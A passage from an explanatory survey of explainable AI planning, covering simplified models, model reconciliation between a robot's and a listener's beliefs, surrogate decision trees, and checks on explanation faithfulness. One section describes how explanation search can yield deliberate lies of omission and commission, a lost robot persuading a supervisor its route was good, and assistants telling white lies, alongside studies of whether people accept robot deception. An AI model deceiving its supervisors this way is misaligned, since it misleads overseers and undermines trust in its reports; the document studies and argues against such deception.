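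Different simplifications can also help people in different ways. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) had 99 people learn rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Some saw full explanations, while others saw versions that removed irrelevant details, grouped similar ones (such as "water or mud"), or did both. Grouping led to more correct answers. People who saw both changes also answered faster than those who saw full explanations or grouping alone. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither change significantly affected confidence. A single measure of effort would hide this difference between speed and accuracy.

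Their way of removing details can also produce a simplification that is accurate for some cases and false for others. In one of their examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers under consideration have spiky leaves, so the explanation can drop that condition without changing any answer. Someone who later applied the shorter rule to a smooth-leaved flower could wrongly conclude that it has a scent.

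A simulated listener may predict human effort better than a solver does. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulated planner that tries to follow directions on a map. The planner's success predicted which directions people rated as helpful, even after controlling for length. Turn-by-turn directions could fail because one mistake made all the later steps wrong, and vague phrases like "somewhere near the middle" made the planner request help repeatedly.

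Another approach is to study what people leave out of their own explanations. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people to explain why one plan took longer than another or why a constraint made a task impossible. The researchers could match 94 per cent of the 160 explanations to details of the planning problem that they could relax. That figure overstates the evidence that people think by simplifying, because the researchers did the matching and almost any reason a person gives will point to some detail. More usefully, the study found that people mentioned how long actions take almost as often as preconditions, so a program that only drops facts would miss many of the simplifications people find natural.

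People's explanations were sometimes wrong too. In a task about a satellite, many people blamed the delay on switching on and calibrating a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else. A program that copied human explanations too closely would copy such mistakes.

### When a true bound is the wrong reason

Soundness relates the simplified model to the decision model, so a sound simplification can still make false claims about the world if the decision model is incomplete. A claim that an agent can't do something may be false if the decision model omits an opportunity. For example, if the chef's model omits a fork in the drawer that could replace the whisk, "no cake is possible" is false however carefully the model is simplified. Omitting an obstacle doesn't make such a claim false, because obstacles only make the task harder. If workmen have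 closed the ramp without the delivery robot's knowledge, it is still true that the parcel can't arrive in three minutes.

Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the agent finds the best policy in its model. A robot that takes the first route in its map file might choose the ramp even if the lift were quicker, and then no true bound could justify its choice. The agent's model must also be made of facts that people can read, and MuZero's latent states have no named facts to drop. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning a readable model in such cases, but a simplification would then be sound only relative to the learned model, which may be wrong about the agent.

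Even when all these assumptions hold, a sound explanation need not describe how the agent reached its decision. The chef's planner may have tried thousands of arm movements without ever identifying the missing whisk as the problem, which a separate analysis did afterwards. The missing whisk could still have caused the failure if the planner would have succeeded with one. But if the planner stopped at a time limit before ruling out every plan, the time limit caused the robot's refusal, and the missing whisk only justifies it.

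The explanation can also mislead someone who wants to fix the problem. If the oven is broken as well, a model that covers only the missing whisk is still sound, because the robot can't make the batter without one. But the owner may buy a whisk and then find that the robot still can't bake a cake. The robot could avoid this by adding a whisk to its full model and planning again before it answers.

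## Explaining to a listener who has a different model

Which facts explain a plan depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose a visitor believes that the lift always takes 4 minutes and the ramp takes 5, and she asks a delivery robot why it isn't taking the lift. The robot could truthfully reply that the ramp takes 5.5 minutes, but that would make the lift look even better to her. If it instead tells her that one lift ride in ten takes 24 minutes, she can work out that the lift averages 6 minutes and see why the robot chose the ramp.

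Some researchers assume that the person and the robot share a model. In that case, according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), an explanation that is correct from the robot's perspective is also perfectly understandable to the person. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) compare explanations that rely on this assumption to a soliloquy. They propose that the agent keep two models, its own and an estimate of the listener's, and explain its plan by correcting the listener's model.

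### Correcting the listener's model

Let M_R be the robot's decision model and M_H the listener's model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan π is the best in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R). The plan puzzles the listener if C(π, M_H) is higher than C\*(M_H), which means that another plan is better in her model.

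An explanation E is a set of changes to her model, each of which brings one detail into line with the robot's. It is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

so that no plan in her corrected model is better than the robot's. The definition assumes that she would find a better plan if there were one.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to carry a block to another place. Fetch may topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move, and put the block down. The listener doesn't know that

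- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

In her model the job takes three steps, and tucking the arm is a waste of time.

A program finds the shortest complete explanation by starting from her model and trying sets of changes, smallest first, until the robot's plan becomes the best one. Here the first fact is enough. But suppose she later learns that moving requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot should tuck its arm and then crouch. The robot's plan looks wrong to her again, even though everything she has learned is true.

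To find an explanation that later facts can't overturn, the program instead starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely withhold. A set is safe to withhold if the plan stays the best whichever of those facts she later learns, if any. Fetch can withhold either of the two requirements for moving, but it has to tell her the other one and the fact that tucking lowers the torso.

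In Chakraborti and colleagues' version, Fetch doesn't tell the listener that its arm must be tucked. She could then ask why it doesn't just crouch, which would take no more steps in her model. The definition allows this because it rules out only better plans, not equally good ones. If Fetch left out the other requirement instead, she would also know why crouching isn't enough.

### Four kinds of explanation

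Chakraborti and colleagues compared two simpler explanations with the two found by searching. They used four problems in each of three standard planning domains, and made the listener's models by randomly deleting requirements and effects of actions from the robot's.

| Kind | What the robot tells the listener | Is the plan sure to be the best in her model? | Can later facts overturn it? | Changes: BlocksWorld | Changes: Rover | Changes: Logistics |
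|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | No | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan patch | Differences about actions in the plan | No | Yes | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan the best | Yes | Yes | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that keep it the best whatever she learns later | Yes | No | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |

In Rover, the robot needed to mention only one or two facts instead of ten, and facts the listener learned later could not overturn the explanation. In Logistics, it had to mention nearly all of them. The searches can be slow, because ten differences give 1,024 possible models and the program has to plan in each one it tries. In one BlocksWorld problem, finding the minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

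A plan patch is quick to compute, but it can leave out the relevant facts. The visitor needs to know about the lift's breakdowns, but the delivery robot's plan uses only the ramp, so a plan patch would include only the fact that the ramp takes 5.5 minutes.

### What the visitor still has wrong

The original method was for plans without chance. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends it to MDPs, where a single change can replace all the probabilities for one action. The visitor's model then needs only one change, to the lift. Once she knows the breakdown rate, she compares 6 minutes for the lift with 5 for the ramp and sees that the ramp is faster. It is still faster if she later learns that it takes 5.5 minutes. The breakdown rate alone is therefore both the minimally complete and the minimally monotonic explanation, and the robot would not correct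 her about the ramp under either method.

She now believes the ramp saves a minute, when it saves half a minute. As a result, she is also wrong about when the robot will switch to the lift. It will switch when the chance of a slow ride falls below 0.075, but she expects it to wait until the chance is below 0.05. If engineers cut slow rides to one in sixteen, the lift will average 5.25 minutes and the robot will take it, which will puzzle her again.

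The robot has answered her question and told her nothing false, but is it honest to stop there? In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that minimal explanations routinely leave known misconceptions in place, and that the listener may base later decisions on them. They think it is unclear what an agent should do about this. People also explain selectively, and the 2017 paper compares this to teaching Newton's physics at school and Einstein's at college.

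Stopping there seems honest if the visitor only wants to know why the robot didn't take the lift, and if she understands that it hasn't checked the rest of her beliefs. It wouldn't be honest if she said "so the ramp saves me a minute" and the robot agreed, or if the robot kept quiet about the ramp because half a minute would make its choice look less impressive. Here the robot could fix the error with one more sentence. A robot with hundreds of differences can't mention them all, but it could prioritize those that would change what the listener does or expects.

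### How people explained and judged plans

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in an empirical study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used maps of a building after a disaster, with rubble blocking some paths. In the first part, participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with an out-of-date map by marking corrections on it. Each participant did this for 12 maps. Twelve participants could say as much as they liked, and most of their explanations were full model patches. Another 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

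Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with the cost of particular alternatives.

In the second part, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were usually right. But whenever the explanation was complete, the route was the best, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have done well too. The plan patches were a harder test, because on four or five of the maps they could not establish that the route was the best. People still tended to judge those routes correctly. The results don't show how well the people who asked for explanations would have done without them.

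The researchers also tried having the robot take the route the person expected, which needs no explanation. These routes had a cost of 16, while the robot's own best routes had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot took the best route on their own map. The points system encouraged caution, but the theory also wrongly assumes that people can always tell which route is best.

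### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

Suppose the robot can't tell whether the visitor thinks the lift never breaks down, or knows about the breakdowns but thinks the ramp takes 7 minutes. It could give her both facts, which would work in either case. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls an explanation that fits several possible listeners at once "conformant". Or the robot could ask her what she thinks and then give her only the fact she needs. Sreedharan and colleagues note that when there are many possible models, the robot has to provide a great deal of information with the first approach or ask a great many questions with the second.

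In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot learns about the listener's model by proposing a plan and an explanation. The listener can reply that some of the corrections don't apply to her model, that the plan still wouldn't work, or that she has a shorter one. They continue until she has no objections. The paper describes the listener's side as an algorithm that checks every plan and looks for a better one, but a real person might accept a plan without checking it. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) starts by giving every model the listener might have the same probability, then adjusts the probabilities as the person argues with the agent.

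A simpler approach is to assume that the listener reasons just as the agent does, but with different probabilities. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026; first presented at a workshop in 2022), the agent chooses the message that most increases the probability such a listener would assign to its real plan. In an earlier user study, people guessed a robot's goal sooner when it announced its most informative actions first than when it listed them in forward or reverse order. The paper also uses the method to choose which parts of a scene to highlight. An agent rewarded for walking on red squares highlighted those squares and the obstacles, but not squares of other colours, which would have suggested a different aim. The highlighting results are preliminary and involved no measurements.

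Persiani and Hellström argue that assuming a shared structure loses nothing, because anything missing from the listener's model can have a probability of zero. But ordinary probabilistic updating never raises a probability from zero. If the visitor's model gives breakdowns a probability of zero, the robot has to change her model, not just give her evidence.

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2019 method does without a listener's model and predicts what will surprise people. Their robot carries boxes around a warehouse and must take fragile ones to a station for inspection. People watched it at work, received explanatory messages one by one, and marked which of its steps made sense. The researchers trained a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple tests, to predict these marks. The robot can then choose the set of messages that minimises

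cost of the messages + α × number of steps predicted not to make sense

where α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with a longer explanation.

The researchers used answers from 38 of the 45 people they recruited, excluding seven who had found nothing puzzling before the first message. The tree scored 0.935 out of 1 in cross-validation, which tests predictions on answers held back from training. It predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected" would be enough to explain the robot's detour, because people could infer that this box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have included both facts.

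The score may overstate how well the method works, since most steps in a delivery probably don't puzzle anyone. The listeners had also all read the same briefing and taken a test on it, so they were unusually alike. A listener who is no longer surprised may still misunderstand the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method doesn't require the messages to be true.

### When the listener has no words for the agent's states

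Correcting a listener's model requires facts that both sides can express, and MuZero's latent states don't provide them. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the listener supplies the vocabulary.

In one of their examples, from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and a user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. The agent can simulate walking left in its own model and find that it fails, but it can't explain why in words the user would understand. So the user provides concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of each, and the researchers train a classifier to recognise each concept in the agent's states.

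The explainer then lists every concept that is absent from the state where walking left failed, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left". The action might require any of them. The explainer samples similar states from the agent's model, and whenever walking left succeeds in a state without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off. "No skull on the left" remains and becomes the explanation. If no concept remains, the system can report that the user's vocabulary isn't sufficient.

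Some alternatives work but cost too much. For these, the explainer finds the lowest cost it has seen for an action when certain concepts are present. In a modified version of the game, it could report that attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The result is a partial symbolic model that covers only the actions and nearby states relevant to the question.

A concept that is nearly always present will survive this process whether or not it matters, so the researchers attach a probability to each explanation. In a simple case, suppose that the classifiers make no mistakes and the explainer begins by giving a concept an even chance of being a requirement. If the concept is present in a share f of all states, and also in all n sampled states where the action worked, the probability that it is a requirement is

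1 / (1 + fⁿ)

This assumes that a concept which isn't a requirement is as common in those n states as anywhere else. After ten states, a concept present half the time has a 99.9 per cent probability of being a requirement, while one present 99 per cent of the time has a probability of only 53 per cent.

In tests on Montezuma's Revenge and two versions of Sokoban, the system always found the right concept, but in one case its confidence was only 0.511 because the concept was so common. The experiments treated the concepts as independent. If a switch always turned on a lamp, "the lamp is on" would pass every test that "the switch is on" passed. If a user had supplied only the lamp concept, the system could confidently give the lamp as the reason when the real reason was the switch. Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily confirm what those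 users already think.

Graduate students found these explanations more useful than simply pointing out the failed action in 19 of 20 responses, and more useful than listing the cost of each step in 16 of 20. In another test, people played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 who received explanations in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw saliency maps. The maps highlighted the switch, but players had to guess what to do with it.

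### Letting the listener correct the robot

All these methods bring the listener's model closer to the agent's, which is a mistake if the agent's model is wrong. A visitor who has just seen a barrier across the ramp shouldn't adopt the robot's belief that the ramp is open.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow either the robot's model or the user's to be corrected. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't pick up the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the object labelled as a green mug in the robot's model. It then checks whether the robot's model includes such objects, whether the robot has located one, and whether something is preventing the action. The first check that fails provides the explanation,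 so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user.

The user can then disagree. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it's open, the system changes the robot's model and makes any newly possible actions available. If the robot hasn't seen an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, and if that fails, it can add the object based on what the user says. These corrections help when the robot has perceived something wrongly, but they could also copy the user's mistakes into the robot's model.

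Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case of an object missing from the robot's model, but only 79 per cent of cases where something else prevented an action. Many of the errors came from obscure names. The robot's model listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92 per cent. One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers, and the team has not yet run a user study.

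### Explanations that are false on purpose

In the original version of model reconciliation, every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the same search can find explanations that are false according to that model. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its owner to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati show that a lie can be shorter than a true explanation. A robot in a damaged building takes a roundabout route to a swimming pool because rubble in two places blocks the direct ones. Its supervisor, who has the old map, asks why. A true explanation has to mention both piles of rubble. But the robot could say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble is blocking the door. Both statements are false, and either would rule out all the shorter routes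 at once. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first a lie of omission, because it removes something from the robot's model, and the second a lie of commission, because it adds something.

They also consider dropping the requirement that the robot's plan be the best in its own model. A robot that had got lost could then use the search to persuade the listener that its route was a good one.

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines lying in a way that doesn't require knowing what a machine believes or intends. A falsehood is a lie if, across many slightly different situations, what the speaker says closely follows what benefits the speaker and has little to do with the facts. The delivery robot's statement about breakdowns isn't a lie by this definition, because the robot would give a different figure if the breakdown rate were different. But the definition applies to statements one at a time, so it wouldn't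 catch a robot that told only the truth and chose which truths to tell by how well they defended its plan.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, one teammate explains a roundabout route by falsely saying that a door is blocked, because describing all the rubble would take too long. Of the participants, 49 judged a human who lied to another human, 50 judged a robot that lied to a human, and 48 imagined lying to a robot. People were fairly receptive to the lie, especially those lying to a robot, about 60 per cent of whom approved. When participants heard that the teammate would find out, only the group lying to a robot still tended to approve. Across all the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against such behaviour.

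The participants also considered the explanation that two parts of the building weren't connected, which was true but had played no part in planning the route. When both teammates were human, 15 per cent objected and more than half approved. Approval was even higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. Many people evidently don't mind an unfaithful justification, at least in a story where the route is good and nobody has to predict what the robot will do next.

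Approving of a lie in a story is also different from being lied to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor who deceives a patient for the patient's own good, a practice that doctors and patients have come to support much less. One objection is that a person can't properly consent to something if they don't know the truth about it. In the British case *Chester v Afshar*, a surgeon was liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation had she known. Another objection is that the liar may be wrong about the consequences. A supervisor who was falsely told that the door to the pool is blocked might still send a rescue team the long way round after somebody has cleared the rubble elsewhere.

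Lies also do cumulative harm, because people who discover them stop believing true explanations as well. This matters more for a robot that works with the same people every day than for one they meet only once. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds that people may not be alert to deception, since they may not realise that what looks like a simple tool has a model of them.

PsyPost's *Robots that lie* describes a later study in which almost 500 people judged different kinds of robot deception. According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), participants tended to hold the robot's developers or owners responsible for lies they found unacceptable.

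## Simple models that imitate the agent

Sometimes only the company that built an agent can see its decision model, or the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. An engineer can still record what the agent does and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. Explanations based on a surrogate describe how the surrogate works rather than how the agent works.

Suppose the delivery robot has logged 100 trips upstairs. It carried a parcel on 60 of them and went up empty to collect one on the other 40. It took the ramp on 55 of the loaded trips and the lift on the other 45 trips. An engineer who has only the log might summarise the robot's choices as "take the ramp when loaded, and otherwise the lift". This rule matches 95 of the 100 choices, so its fidelity is 95 per cent.

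### Fitting a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

To fit a surrogate, the engineer collects situations along with the agent's action in each, and decides what form the surrogate may take. It could be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short program. A learning algorithm then searches for the tree, list or program that best reproduces the actions, usually with a limit on its size. If π is the agent's policy and g is the surrogate, fidelity over n situations is

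fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(s) = π(s)]

where 1[...] is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. Some of these situations should be new to the surrogate, because a large enough tree can simply memorise the ones it learned from. When the outputs are numbers, researchers often use R² instead, which is the share of the variation in the agent's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

Global fidelity is how well the simple model matches the agent across all situations, and local fidelity is how well it does so in situations close to the one a listener asks about. The two can differ widely. On the five trips that broke the engineer's rule, somebody had loaded the robot at its charger instead of in the mail room. A visitor who asks about one of those trips would get an explanation based on a rule that is always wrong when the robot is loaded at its charger, even though it is right 95 per cent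 of the time overall.

### A decision tree that plays Pong

Policy distillation means copying an agent's policy into another model. A decision tree that learns only from the agent's own games will eventually make a move the agent wouldn't have made and reach positions for which it has no examples. An earlier method called DAgger addresses this by letting the tree play, recording what the agent would have done in each position the tree reached, and fitting a new tree to the enlarged data.

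Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with a method called VIPER, which concentrates on the positions where mistakes are costly. It samples each position s in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the value of the position if the agent plays on as usual, minus its value if the agent first takes the worst available action. Positions where any move will do get almost no weight.

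A corridor example shows why a simple model shouldn't be judged only by how often it agrees with the agent. The best prize is down a turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The agent walks left from nearly everywhere, then turns. A policy that always walks left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the turning, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. Always walking right earns nearly as much as the agent does, even though it disagrees with the agent almost everywhere.

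For the Atari game Pong, VIPER copied a neural network into a tree with 769 nodes that also achieved a perfect score. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. A tree with a single test was enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the network. A tree that size is too large to read in full, but explaining one action requires only the path that leads to it.

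Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could prove safe, so they meant the tree to replace the network. Once it does, the agent acts by following the tree, and the path through the tree faithfully explains each decision. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is only a surrogate and may have faults that the network doesn't. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trials, but a formal check showed that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly, though the researchers couldn't rule out other faults in it. They repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but that proof doesn't apply to the network.

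### Putting a decision path into words

A path through a decision tree is a list of tests, which many people would find hard to interpret. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues use DAgger to distil an agent into a decision tree. They then extract the path for one decision and have a language model explain it in plain English. The method needs only the agent's observed states and actions.

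The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explore every room before clearing anything, while others clear rubble as soon as they find it. In some situations, both kinds of agent would make the same next move. GPT-4 identified an explorer's strategy in 90 per cent of these ambiguous cases when it was given the decision path. It never did so when given only examples of the agent's behaviour, or no information about that behaviour, because it assumed that any agent on a rescue mission would be clearing rubble. Even with the path, GPT-4 named the agent's specific goal only 35 per cent of the time.

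Zhang and colleagues could mark these answers because they had written the agents' policies themselves, but a tree can probably copy hand-written policies more easily than it could copy a neural network.

In a study with 29 participants, these explanations helped people predict the agent's next move better than no explanation did, and about as well as explanations by a human expert. But participants didn't significantly prefer them to explanations based on examples of behaviour, which helped much less. Some admitted that the example-based explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked them anyway, because they might have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot statements that the language model had made up.

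The tree may copy the agent inaccurately, and the language model may then describe the tree inaccurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to reflect the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people manage with rough ideas of what their pets are thinking.

### Why the robot really took the ramp

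The delivery robot's model only compares average times and has no variable for whether the robot is carrying a parcel. From the mail room the ramp is quicker, as before, but from the charger the ramp takes 7 minutes and the lift still averages 6, so the robot takes the lift. The engineer's rule works because most loaded trips start in the mail room and all empty trips start at the charger.

A more careful engineer might notice this and propose "take the ramp from the mail room", which matches all 100 trips. But suppose the building's owner improves the lift so that it breaks down on only 2 per cent of rides. Its average time falls to 4 + 20 × 0.02 = 4.4 minutes, and the robot starts taking it from both places. Neither rule reflects the change, so if the robot repeated the same 100 trips, the original rule would match 40 of its choices and the second would match 45.

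Logging more trips before the improvement wouldn't have helped, because the breakdown rate was 10 per cent throughout and a learning algorithm can't learn the effect of something that never varies. Even a surrogate that matched a million such trips perfectly could contain no information about breakdowns.

### Surrogates in unfamiliar conditions

Something similar happens when researchers simplify a neural network's internal representations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. They then simplified the part of the network that selects which earlier bracket to match, keeping only the directions along which its representations varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified version made nearly all the same predictions as the original on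 familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for the new patterns.

A simplified model can also make a network look better than it is. In another version, the researchers made the network attend only to the bracket it had scored highest. This simplified version matched the original on most brackets but was slightly more accurate on those nested more deeply than any in training.

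Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks that completed computer code. The worst case was a component that helps to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75 per cent of the relevant predictions unchanged in Java, the language used in training, but as few as 61 per cent in languages the network hadn't seen. More deeply nested Java code showed no such drop, so not every change of conditions causes trouble. The models were still small. The researchers simplified one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying several at once could produce larger differences.

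Fidelity can also be mistaken for accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. If the network's errors had been unrelated to the inputs, the two linear models would have been nearly the same, so the surrogate probably copied some of the network's systematic errors.

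Eshbaugh's second example used California house prices. The network learned from the middle 80 per cent of areas by income. Although the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth, it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the richest tenth. The surrogate's accuracy about prices matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what makes houses expensive, but not to someone who wants to know why the network gave a high estimate.

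### What simplicity costs

Simpler explanations are often less faithful. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much less, using image classifiers rather than agents. Saliency maps for these classifiers often show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. These maps look grainy, so many methods smooth them. One method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for many slightly altered copies of the image, which amounts to explaining a smoother surrogate of the classifier.

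Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a map's complexity by how much fine detail it contained. On one network, SmoothGrad reduced complexity from 0.390 to 0.286, and they reported the difference, 0.104, as an "explanation gap." This measure counts any change in the amount of detail as a loss of faithfulness, even if the detail had no bearing on the decision. It can therefore show how much a method altered the map, but not how misleading the new map is.

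More usefully, they also found that when they trained the network with smoother internal functions, its unsmoothed map had a complexity of only 0.202 and needed no surrogate. Like replacing a Pong network with a tree, this simplifies the system itself, so the explanation leaves out less. But it explains only the new network's decisions.

### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a statistical account of why explanations that fit the data can still be wrong. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

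Methods for explaining neural networks can fail in a similar way. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used the internal activity of the language model BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative. They did better than guessing at every layer of the network, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about reviews.

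The paper treats an explanation as an estimate. Researchers choose a range of questions about the system, a set of admissible explanations, and a way to score wrong answers. The error of explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a question drawn from the chosen range, D is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over questions. The questions can be causal, such as what the system would do if something were different. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is "identifiable". Otherwise, the data can't determine which explanation is right.

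The delivery robot shows how much depends on the questions. The table gives the number of choices that each explanation gets right.

| Explanation | 95 ordinary trips | 5 trips loaded at the charger | The same 100 trips after the lift improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the ramp when loaded | 95 | 0 | 40 |
| Takes the ramp from the mail room | 95 | 5 | 45 |
| Takes the route with the shorter average time | 95 | 5 | 100 |

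On ordinary trips, all three explanations are perfect. Preferring the simplest doesn't identify the true one, because the first two are equally simple and the true one is no simpler. More questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, and in this example a question about a better lift is needed to leave just one.

Sometimes more than one part of a system is enough to produce its output. In the paper's smallest example, two internal parts copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. "Part A turns the output on", "part B turns the output on" and "both do" all predict every output correctly. To show that both parts matter, a researcher has to change the parts themselves, for example by switching on each one while the input is off. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which tests will be needed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers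 who can't tell the remaining explanations apart report all of them, instead of only the one their method happened to find.

A researcher could still choose questions that make a favourite explanation look good, but the framework requires them to state which questions they chose. Researchers who use the framework can still believe that a network implements one true algorithm, but to identify it they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

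### Checking claims by running the agent

If the engineer can run the robot as well as read its log, they can refute the rule about loads with one experiment. They can put the robot in the mail room without a parcel and see that it still takes the ramp.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of check. Their system, FAX, has a language model draft an explanation of another AI agent's decision using standard explanation tools. The language model then breaks the draft into separate claims and looks for tests that could prove the doubtful ones wrong, running the agent up to three times per claim. Suppose one claim is that the agent decided to make a stone pickaxe because it was interested in iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. It drops or rewrites the claim if the agent still makes the pickaxe, and can keep the claim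 if the agent does something else. When a test is inconclusive, FAX leaves the claim out or presents it as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three agents that play Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making. They had trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to explain what each would do. For each of 41 questions about the agents, another language model used the explanation to make five predictions of the form "if this changes, the agent will do that". The researchers then ran the agent to see whether each prediction came true.

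With FAX's explanations, 46 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. The same system without the checks scored 17 per cent, although its explanations were just as fluent and relevant. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it, without running the agent, raised the score only to 18 per cent, so rewriting alone doesn't explain FAX's higher score.

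This result may partly reflect how the test worked, because the predictions depended on what each explanation said. FAX can report that the agent did something else once the iron was gone, and a prediction based on that report would be easy to get right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explanations that describe a few simple, directly tested behaviours may lead to easier predictions. They also didn't compare FAX with a system that could run the agent equally often without targeting particular claims.

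FAX had no clear advantage on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. It scored 0.70 on these, while a language model with no access to the system it was explaining scored 0.74. Guessing would score about 0.5. The language model could apparently predict the system's behaviour from general knowledge of what makes people ill or likely to default, so its explanations could score well without being based on the system.

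Checking also more than doubles the amount of text FAX processes, from 14,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per question to about 38,700. Kim and colleagues used only one family of language models and haven't tested whether people understand agents better with FAX's explanations. They also warn that a "verified" claim has passed only the tests FAX tried, in one situation, and that other factors may matter too.

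The method works only if someone can run the agent and change what the claim is about. FAX changes what the agent observes, such as its surroundings and what it is carrying. The delivery robot doesn't observe the lift's breakdown rate, which is stored in its model. Someone who could change only the robot's observations could show that the parcel doesn't matter, but they would have to change the model to show that breakdowns matter.

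## Testing whether the stated reason produced the decision

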